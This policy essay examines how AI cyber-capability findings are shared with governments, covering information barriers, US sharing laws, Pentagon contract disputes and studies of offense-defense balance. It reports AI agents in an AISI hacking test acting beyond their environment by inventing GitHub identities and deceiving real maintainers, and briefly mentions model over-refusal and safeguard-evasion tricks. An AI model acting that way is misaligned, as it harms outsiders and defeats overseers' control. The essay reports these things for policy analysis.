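AISI's open reports gave defenders warning of this kind. In the spring, AISI reported that Mythos Preview could complete The Last Ones, its 32-step network attack. By late July, the joint assessment from NIST reported that Kimi K3 had completed the same attack once in ten attempts. Defenders who took the first report seriously and had the staff and money to act had a few months to improve weak defences before a downloadable model could complete the attack.

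### When publication helps attackers

Supporters of secrecy reply that publishing details of an attack before a fix is ready helps attackers more than defenders. This argument is stronger for some kinds of findings than for others.

The argument for withholding details is strongest for specific flaws, which most users can do little about until the maker writes a patch. But this is a reason to tell the maker privately and publish later, which security researchers routinely do without classifying anything. Classification can prevent researchers from warning even the maker. The argument holds for longer when a fix takes years, as with the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found, and becomes weak once most users have installed a patch.

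The risk of publishing a test method depends largely on what testers release. A guide to measuring uplift explains how to choose a comparison group and judge whether a difference is real, which is of no use to someone planning an attack. But a program that sorts working exploits from broken ones could help an attacker directly.

Testers can publish a test's results while withholding its dangerous parts. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the US testing centre, now called CAISSI. Scale tested about 30 leading models and reported that they were generally right about half the time, while the best reached roughly 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. Developers can use that finding to improve their safeguards.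 Scale keeps the test data private, mainly to stop models from learning the answers in advance, but this also keeps the answers from anyone trying to make a chemical weapon.

The argument for classification is weaker for capability levels. Criminals may learn from a score which model to try, but they can also find out by testing the ones on sale. They can't use an unreleased model unless they steal it. A foreign intelligence agency might learn which company's weights are most worth stealing, though it would probably want those weights anyway. Defenders gain more from the scores because they have few other ways to learn what attacks to expect. Publishing the level doesn't require publishing the logs, which show how the model carried out the attack.

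The case for secrecy is usually weakest for evidence of misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers or users didn't intend. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge, AI agents had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI published this a week after discovering it. According to Nolan, Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The agents had invented identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to deceive real software maintainers.

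Maintainers needed to know this, because a helpful stranger offering them code might be an AI agent that was acting outside its test environment. Attackers learned very little, since criminals have been sending deceptive messages for decades. Other developers could check their own logs for the same behaviour, which they would have had less reason to do if AISI had kept quiet.

There can be good reasons to withhold the details of a finding. Testers who find the exact prompt that makes a commercial model act against its users should give the developer time to fix the problem before publishing it, much as they would with a software flaw. A detailed account of how a model's safety training fails could also help a rival government sabotage that model. Neither risk justifies hiding that the failure occurred.

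The American framework has no process for companies to report incidents publicly, according to Axios, whereas European law requires the makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. In May, before the order, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) had described information sharing as an ongoing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Under the framework, an American maintainer targeted by an escaped agent would have to rely on the company responsible choosing to tell them.

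## Rules and barriers that keep shared findings to defensive use

A company that finds a dangerous ability in its model can attach conditions when it shares the result with a government. A purpose limit forbids using the shared material for anything other than the purpose it was shared for. An information barrier separates people, systems or records so that the material doesn't reach other parts of an organisation. The two work best together, because a barrier doesn't control what people do with the material they receive, and without a barrier, a purpose limit relies on the government's hackers to ignore what they know.

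### The parts of a barrier

A working barrier has seven parts, and each can fail in a way that an alert outsider could notice.

| Part | What it should settle | One way it fails | How the failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Which named people may see the material | A recipient moves to a hacking unit | Staff records show the move, or a false detail planted in that person's copy turns up elsewhere |
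| Systems | Which computers may hold it | Someone copies it to a network that hackers also use | A search of that network finds the file |
| Purpose | Which uses are allowed | The wording is so broad that it covers attacks | Lawyers approve an offensive request without treating it as an exception |
| Derived material | Whether the limits cover exploits, prompts and notes made from the original | The agency deletes the report but keeps an exploit built from it | A hacking tool uses the same flaw, and the agency has no dated record of finding it separately |
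| Destruction | When the agency must delete everything | Backups survive | An auditor restores a backup and finds the file |
| Audit | Who checks, and what they can see | The agency chooses which logs the auditor sees | The auditor's count of sessions doesn't match the computer's own |
| Breach | Who must be told, and what penalty follows | The company's only remedy is to leave a partnership it can't afford to lose | Auditors record violations but nobody loses access |

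Material derived from shared findings is easy to overlook. For example, defenders who receive a report of a flaw may write an exploit to confirm it, and the exploit is more useful to an attacker than the report.

An agency can also say that it found the flaw itself, which is often plausible now that many people search the same software with AI. Dated records could settle whether it did. Whenever the agency's hackers found a flaw, they could give an auditor a digital fingerprint of their notes. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal the flaw, but it would later prove that the notes existed on that date.

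### Two American laws on sharing

Congress passed a law in 2002 to encourage companies to tell the government about weaknesses in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water plants. A company marks the information as protected and submits it to the Department of Homeland Security. Under the U.S. Code (2024), federal employees can't use or disclose it for purposes other than the law's own without the company's written consent. There are exceptions for criminal investigations and for disclosure to Congress and its audit office.

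The purpose limit is loose, because the law covers information submitted for security, analysis, warning, recovery or any "other informational purpose". An agency can also freely use the same information if it gets it another way. An official who knowingly discloses protected information can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their job, but these penalties don't cover misuse without disclosure. An official who properly received a report on a water plant's controllers and used it to plan an attack on a foreign plant would break the purpose limit without committing the crime of disclosure. The company that submitted the report couldn't sue over a leak or misuse, because the law gives it no right to.

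The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has a tighter purpose limit. The U.S. Code lets federal agencies use the threat information they receive "solely for" listed purposes and bans every other use. The list covers:

- protecting computer systems
- identifying threats, their sources and security flaws
- responding to specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm
- responding to serious threats to children
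- preventing, investigating, disrupting or prosecuting certain crimes, including computer fraud and espionage

General foreign intelligence isn't on the list, so an agency would struggle to justify using a shared flaw to read a foreign ministry's email. It could more easily defend breaking into a criminal gang's server to stop an attack, because that would disrupt a listed crime. The U.S. Code puts a very similar limit on reports that companies make after a cyberattack.

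The 2015 law puts weaker limits on who receives the information. DHS runs the main system for collecting it, and the president can't choose the Pentagon or the NSA to run an additional one. But DHS must automatically send copies to several departments, including the Pentagon. The departments can delay or change the reports only if all their heads agree and every department is treated the same. DHS therefore can't withhold a report of a dangerous flaw from the Pentagon alone. The law calls for audits, and for "appropriate sanctions" against employees who knowingly break the rules, but it lets officials decide what those sanctions are.

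The law also covers only some of what AI testers share. A report of a software flaw fits the law's definition of threat information, but a copy of a model probably doesn't. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises companies joining the Gold Eagle clearinghouse to confirm that the law protects what they exchange.

The 2015 law may soon lapse. A stopgap keeps its liability protections in force until 11 December 2026, and industry groups want Congress to extend them through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, won't accept a long-term renewal without a provision on speech. If the law lapses, its limits on use will still cover information that companies shared beforehand,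 but not new reports.

### NASA's safety reports and the FBI's wall

Another approach is to give the information to an organisation that has no reason to misuse it. The Federal Aviation Administration wants pilots to report their mistakes so that others can learn from them, but it can also suspend their licences. It started a reporting scheme in 1975 and soon concluded that pilots would be more open with a neutral body. Since 1976, pilots have sent their reports to NASA, which cannot punish them.

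NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to a public database. FAA rules bar the agency from using the reports for enforcement, except those about accidents or crimes. The FAA also waives the penalty for many unintentional violations if the pilot reported the incident within ten days.

A civilian testing centre could handle AI findings the way NASA handles pilots' safety reports, because it has no hackers. But while NASA can make a report safe to publish by removing the pilot's name, removing the name of the company that found an unpatched software flaw doesn't make the flaw any less dangerous. The testing centre would need to tell the software's maker about the flaw while keeping it from hackers elsewhere in the government.

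A barrier can also block information that people urgently need. A 1978 law let the FBI wiretap suspected spies and terrorists under looser rules than in ordinary criminal cases. Judges and officials worried that prosecutors would use these wiretaps to get around the criminal rules. In 1995 the Justice Department limited contact between intelligence investigators and prosecutors. FBI staff came to apply the limits more strictly than the department had written them, creating a barrier that people called "the wall".

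In August 2001, the FBI learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, was in the United States. An analyst believed that the "wall" between intelligence and criminal investigations barred criminal investigators from joining the search for him. One investigator, who was working on al-Qaeda's bombing of the USS Cole, protested by email that "someday someone will die". Mihdhar helped hijack one of the planes on 11 September. The 9/11 Commission later found that everyone involved had been confused about the rules, and that the investigator could legally have joined the search. Nobody knows whether he would have found Mihdhar in time. Congress relaxed the restrictions that October.

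A barrier around AI findings should therefore keep material given to an agency's defenders from reaching its hackers, but let the hackers warn the defenders immediately if they learn of a coming attack. The rules also need to be simple enough that a worried analyst doesn't have to guess what they allow.

### What the AI order promises

Section 3(b)(ii) of Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, makes early government access to covered frontier models subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, "use" and "nondisclosure".

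A "use" requirement could forbid the NSA from hacking foreign networks with the model, or just specify which computers staff must run it on. A nondisclosure requirement would stop officials from giving the company's secrets to outsiders, but it wouldn't necessarily stop one part of the NSA from sharing them with another.

Section 5(c) adds that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government or its employees. Section 5(a) leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, including the NSA's power to spy abroad. Both clauses are standard in executive orders, so they don't show that the government plans to misuse models. Because of them, a company couldn't rely on the order alone in court and would need a separate contract with enforceable terms. In June, Ropes & Gray noted that the details were still to be negotiated and that developers should study them before taking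 part.

According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, the largely unpublished framework for early access was supposed to specify the terms of use and nondisclosure, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. People briefed on the framework later told Axios it would limit employees' access to models and require high-security storage and detailed logs of who used the models.

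No ban on offensive use is publicly known. The reported rules mostly cover who can receive a model and which systems it can run on, and would help protect it from theft. Usage logs could also help an auditor, but only if the terms specify what staff may do with the model. If the NSA's hackers are allowed to use it, a log showing that they did so is not evidence that they broke the terms.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This could shorten how long the agency has access to a model before the public does. A nearly finished model may also already have its safeguards, though testers would still want them removed.

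### The contract disputes of 2026

Companies that sell models to the government can also set limits in their contracts. The best-known attempt is Anthropic's, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes its terms. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work. By January 2026 the usage policy for the Pentagon expressly permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

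The contract limited use to certain purposes, but Anthropic couldn't check whether the Pentagon was obeying it. The company couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk score that the system gave each one.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow every lawful use of its model. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply the model without the limits. The company refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from doing business with the company.

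Hegseth used two laws for the designation, and two courts have reached opposite results:

- In August Judge Rita Lin of the district court in San Francisco struck down the designation under one law. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, though she said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.
- In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

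On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

The majority's concern has some basis, since models sometimes refuse legitimate requests. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. The Pentagon could also test each new version before relying on it.

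OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon in February. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) rules out using the model for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit". The contract otherwise allows "all lawful purposes". OpenAI kept more control than Anthropic had, because it runs the model in the cloud with its own safeguards and involves security-cleared staff. These arrangements give it a better chance of noticing a breach.

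On 2 March OpenAI added that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the company's services. Serving them would require a new agreement. This is the clearest public limit on recipients in either dispute, but the new contract language OpenAI quoted covers only domestic surveillance, not the exclusion of the NSA. The exclusion also doesn't clearly apply to Cyber Command, which isn't an intelligence agency. The statement came three months before the executive order, so it doesn't show what access the NSA may have had since then.

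The limits that Anthropic and OpenAI publicised didn't cover hacking foreign networks. Anthropic's policy expressly allowed it, and OpenAI's contract allows lawful uses that its other terms don't forbid. The NSA's reported use of Claude Mythos in offensive operations therefore may not have broken Anthropic's terms, even though the company had presented Project Glasswing as defensive. The terms under which the NSA received Mythos aren't public.

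The Anthropic dispute may discourage other companies from asking for strict terms. The Pentagon treated Anthropic's limits on use as part of the case for calling the company a security risk. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, and a small developer might not survive a similar dispute.

### Sharing a filter instead of secrets

Partners can avoid some of these problems by sharing less. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after US nuclear weapons, knows which questions would help someone build a bomb but can't tell an AI company everything it knows. Anthropic has the users' conversations but wants to keep them private. In August 2025 they announced a classifier, a program that separates dangerous nuclear conversations from harmless ones. They built it as follows:

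1. NNSA specialists tested Claude and gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish weapons work from ordinary questions about nuclear power or medicine.
2. Anthropic used the list to generate hundreds of artificial prompts, some dangerous and some harmless.
3. It tested the classifier on these prompts. The program caught 94.8% of the dangerous ones and raised no false alarms.
4. Anthropic began running it on real conversations with Claude.

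The classifier was less accurate on real conversations and flagged some harmless discussions of Middle East news. Anthropic therefore added a further check that reviewed flagged conversations together to judge them in context.

The arrangement didn't require the NNSA to reveal weapon designs or Anthropic to send the agency users' conversations. In early March 2026, after the president's directive, the NNSA sent Anthropic "stop-work" orders, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Even after those orders, Anthropic could still run the filter it already had, though it might need the agency's help to update it.

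Someone who tries enough questions may still learn which ones a filter blocks, and so what the government considers dangerous. The method also suits nuclear weapons better than hacking, because few ordinary users need help with bomb design, whereas a security engineer and a criminal may ask for the same exploit. It doesn't work at all for software flaws, because the software's maker needs the details to write a patch.

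### One finding under weak and strong terms

Suppose a safety test of an unreleased model uncovers a flaw in software that lets staff log in to their office network from home, and the model writes a working exploit for it. American hospitals and several foreign ministries use the software. The AI company reports the finding to an agency that both defends networks and hacks into them. The software's maker will need 20 days to write a patch once it learns of the flaw.

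| Part | Weak terms | Strong terms |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | "Authorised government personnel" | Twelve named people in the defensive unit |
| Systems | The agency's main classified network | A separate system that records every session |
| Purpose | "National security purposes" | Confirming the flaw, warning users and helping the maker to fix it |
| Derived material | Not mentioned | The same limits as the original report |
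| Destruction | When "no longer needed" | 30 days after the patch, including backups |
| Audit | The agency checks itself | An outside inspector chooses which sessions to examine |
| Breach | The company may end the agreement | Notice within three days, loss of access and a penalty that a court can enforce |

Under the weak terms, the company also agrees to keep quiet while the agency reviews the flaw. The review takes 30 days, so the patch comes out on day 50. The agency's hackers can use the exploit from the first day until then, and after that against ministries that are slow to install the patch. This wouldn't break any of the agreed terms, and the VEP might not stop them either, because it has an exemption for agreements with partners.

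Under the strong terms, the company tells the maker on the first day, and the patch comes out on day 20. Until then, the agency's defenders can advise hospitals to switch off remote logins. The agency loses a chance to read the ministries' email, which could matter if one of them is planning an attack. In return, hospitals get the patch 30 days sooner.

Someone might still cheat. Suppose one of the twelve defenders spends five sessions adapting the exploit for use against a foreign ministry. A list of names wouldn't reveal this, because that person is allowed to use the system, so the inspector has to examine what happened in each session. If the inspector checks a random 10% of sessions, the chance of examining at least one of the five is:

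1 − (1 − 0.10)^5 = 41%

Checking 30% of sessions raises the chance to 83%. But the defender could instead describe the flaw to a hacker over lunch, which would leave no record for the inspector to find. The hacker could then write a new exploit and use it until the ministry installed the patch.

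## How much partnerships add to what agencies could do anyway

Supporters of these partnerships often reply to critics that an agency such as the NSA would get the same capability without them. Whether that reply is right depends on three factors:

addition = p × g × m

Here p is the chance that something shared for defence is used offensively. The gain, g, is how much more the agency can do with it each month than with its next-best source, and m is the number of months before that source catches up. If any of the three is close to zero, the partnership adds almost nothing.

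Secrecy makes p hard to estimate, though p was high for Claude Mythos if officials were right that the NSA tested the model against foreign networks. The evidence on g and m is better.

### The next-best source

Agencies had powerful tools before AI, such as EternalBlue, and they can buy finished exploits from specialist companies. But skilled exploit writers are scarce, so a model is likely to add most when an agency wants many exploits quickly or one for an obscure product.

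The best-known claim that Mythos had close substitutes is the "not uniquely good" letter that more than 100 security experts signed in June. According to SC Media, Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, led the group. Their comparison covered only what users could do with the trick for evading safeguards that had prompted the export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They argued that the trick only let users review code for security flaws, and that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese model Kimi could do similar work. The signatories wanted the models back, which gave them a reason to play down the danger.

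An agency that is good at building systems around AI models might get a lot out of a weaker model when looking for flaws. Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute think tank, describes how Niels Provos used the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 with a good scaffold to replicate some of Mythos's findings, though replicating a known finding is easier than making it first. Johnson (2026), in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, reports an Anthropic experiment on 15 open-source projects using Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. Agents working separately found 21 flaws, while agents that shared information found 266 using about four times as many tokens.

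Cheaper models also allow more attempts. Albert Ziegler of XBOW, a company that sells automated hacking tests, told Johnson that mid-tier models given more time can now overtake the leading ones, which they couldn't do six months earlier. That matters more to criminals than to the NSA, which can afford the best models.

Tests of exploit writing show a much wider gap. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared four models on two hacking benchmarks.

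| Model | Writing exploits (ExploitBench) | Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21.4% | 39.3% |

GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview on the puzzles, as expected from the letter. ExploitBench is closer to an attacker's work. It gives the model a flawed version of Chrome's JavaScript engine, along with the patch for the flaw, and awards points for each step towards full control.

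Those points can make a weak model look more useful than it is, because an exploit that only crashes a browser doesn't give a spy access. NIST reports that in the July tests of Kimi K3, the strongest American models could run arbitrary code using 20 of 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 could not do so with any. XBOW, however, found Mythos Preview better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. XBOW's result may differ because much of its testing involves live websites. On this evidence, g is probably small for finding ordinary flaws and much larger for writing difficult exploits.

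### How long the lead lasts

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's newer *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI and puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The methods differ, so the two figures don't show that the gap has grown again. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

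Commercial rivals catch up sooner. By July, four publicly released closed models had completed AISI's 32-step network attack, and the best succeeded in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for Mythos Preview in April. But testers had switched off those models' filters. An agency that can't persuade a developer to switch off the filters has to wait for an open-weight model, whose refusals it can remove itself.

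### Two illustrations

Suppose an agency could write 20 useful exploits a month with a new model that has no safeguards, and 12 with its next-best source, so g is 8. Suppose also a 50% chance that the model is put to offensive use. These numbers are invented, but the seven-month figure in the table comes from the estimates for open-weight models.

| | Model due for public release in 30 days | Model that is never released |
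|---|---|---|
| Chance of crossing over (p) | 50% | 50% |
| Extra exploits per month (g) | 8 | 8 |
| Months of lead (m) | 1 | 7 |
| Expected extra exploits | 4 | 28 |

If the agency's own tools could write 19 exploits a month, the totals would fall to 0.5 and 3.5. The reply that agencies would get the capability anyway would then be nearly right in the first case and still fairly good in the second.

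The first case also assumes that the agency gives up its special version when the public gets the model, or that it could buy an equivalent that day. If the agency kept a copy without safeguards while everyone else got one that refuses hacking requests, its lead could last about as long as in the second case. Requiring the agency to delete its copy may therefore matter more than the length of its early access.

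The formula includes only exploits written during the lead, but a backdoor into a foreign ministry's network, or the emails copied from it, could be useful for years afterwards.

### What Project Glasswing did for defenders

The best measure of the defensive gain comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a study of Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Mosk counted the flaws that 13 large American organisations with access, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, disclosed each month from October 2025 to September 2026. He compared the counts with those for 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from all its models.

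The method assumes that disclosures in both groups would have grown at the same rate without Mythos. Several checks support this. The groups didn't diverge significantly in the months before access, repeating the analysis with a pretend launch date a year earlier showed no effect, and Mosk found no sign that China had tightened its disclosure rules.

Disclosures by the Glasswing firms rose by about 120% relative to those by the Chinese firms, or roughly 36 extra flaws per firm each month. High-impact flaws rose most, to about two and a half times their earlier level. The average firm's own staff found about 4 of its disclosed flaws a month before access and 32 a month afterwards.

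Mythos may not have caused the whole increase. Outside researchers, who had no access to it, also reported about three times as many flaws in these firms' products. Mosk allowed for a separate jump in February, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and this lowered the increase linked to Mythos to about 63%. That estimate may be too low, because some firms were already using Mythos in March. The increase was only about 40% when measured against a second comparison group, 26 large firms outside China, though that comparison ends in May.

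The extra discoveries didn't slow repairs to the flaws that firms disclosed. Mosk's estimates rule out an increase of more than about 13% in the time makers took to fix flaws reported by one large outside programme. But Mosk's study implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month, whereas Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month. Open-source projects were further behind on repairs. Aspen Digital reports that by 22 May Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75 of them.

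Firms without access seem to have benefited indirectly. Researchers who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. These researchers were as likely as before to be active in a given month. Part of the 57% fall may be a continuation of an earlier decline.

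### Whether attackers gained or lost

The share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds from 1.4%, relative to the Chinese firms. But both before and after the launch, attackers exploited about 6.5 of each month's newly disclosed flaws within three months. More disclosures can lower the share without preventing any attacks. For example, 6.5 of about 340 flaws is 1.9%, but if disclosures rise by two-thirds and the 6.5 stays the same, the share falls to 1.1%.

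So there is no evidence that the extra disclosures helped attackers, and none yet that they stopped attacks. The numbers are so small that a moderate change in either direction could go unnoticed. Before the launch, attackers had probably already prepared many of the exploits they used in those months, so any benefit would take time to appear.

Mosk's study ends too early to settle the question. Its data on exploitation stop on 28 October, and *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical flaws in late October that people called "Black October". The study also records when makers release patches but not when users install them.

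Mosk's method cannot detect secret use, so his results would look the same whether the NSA had used Mythos Preview to break into no foreign networks or into dozens. He assumes that attackers had no access to the model, but the NSA reportedly did. His records of exploitation depend on someone detecting and reporting an attack, which a competent spy agency tries to prevent. The count of disclosures would also omit any flaw that the NSA found and kept secret.

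The defensive gain that Mosk measured came from giving the model to companies that could fix their own software. Those companies could have had the model even if the NSA had not, so their gain doesn't justify the agency's access. The agency's tests of classified networks count in favour of its access, but nobody has published a measure of how much safer the tests made those networks.

Glasswing also affects how much an agency gains from Mythos. Each patch to Microsoft's software may destroy an exploit that the NSA was keeping. Chinese firms can't use Mythos to find flaws in their own products, so an American agency that searches those products with it may keep its advantage longer. Some outside researchers started looking for flaws in Chinese code, but too few to show that they made up for the firms' lack of access.

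### If both sides get better models

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when attackers and defenders both search harder. In their model, software contains N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D. Each side's finds are random, so the defender has missed a fraction (N − D) / N of the attacker's. The attacker's expected number of zero-days is:

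A × (N − D) / N

With 10 flaws and equal effort on both sides, it works out as follows.

| Flaws each side finds | Attacker's expected zero-days |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

More searching helps the attacker at first, because the two sides seldom find the same flaws. Once each side has found half the flaws, further searching helps the defender, because the defender also finds most of the flaws that the attacker finds. The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that a flaw found by one side is no more likely to be found by the other. If similar AI tools tend to find the same flaws, defenders do better than the model predicts.

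Glasswing doesn't test this pattern directly, because it mainly strengthened the defenders. The model predicts fewer zero-days in that case, but how many fewer depends on the total number of flaws. Suppose each side finds 2 of 10 flaws, and the defender then finds 120% more, or 4.4. The attacker's expected zero-days fall from 1.6 to 1.1, or 30%. If each side instead starts with 20 of 1,000 flaws and the defender again finds 120% more, they fall from 19.6 to 19.1, a change too small for Mosk to have detected. His results therefore fit the model if most flaws remain undiscovered, though they would also fit a delay before the benefits appear.

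If most flaws do remain, sharing a model with both software makers and an agency helps the agency a great deal. In the 1,000-flaw example, if each side finds 44 flaws instead of 20, the agency's expected zero-days rise from 19.6 to 42.1, even though the makers also find more than twice as many flaws.

Defenders also have to keep investing to reach the point where more searching favours them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) stresses that leading technology companies do this but that other organisations may not. A hospital that doesn't install patches stays exposed no matter how many flaws Microsoft finds. In the model in *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), even defenders who invest can see their early advantage shrink as they come to rely on more AI defences, because attackers can use AI to wear those defences down.

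*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that it is probably not very useful to ask which side the balance favours, since the aim is to push it towards defence either way. Governments and developers can do that partly by choosing who gets a model first. If software makers get it first, they can patch some flaws before an agency finds them. Executive Order 14409 allows the government to get it first instead.
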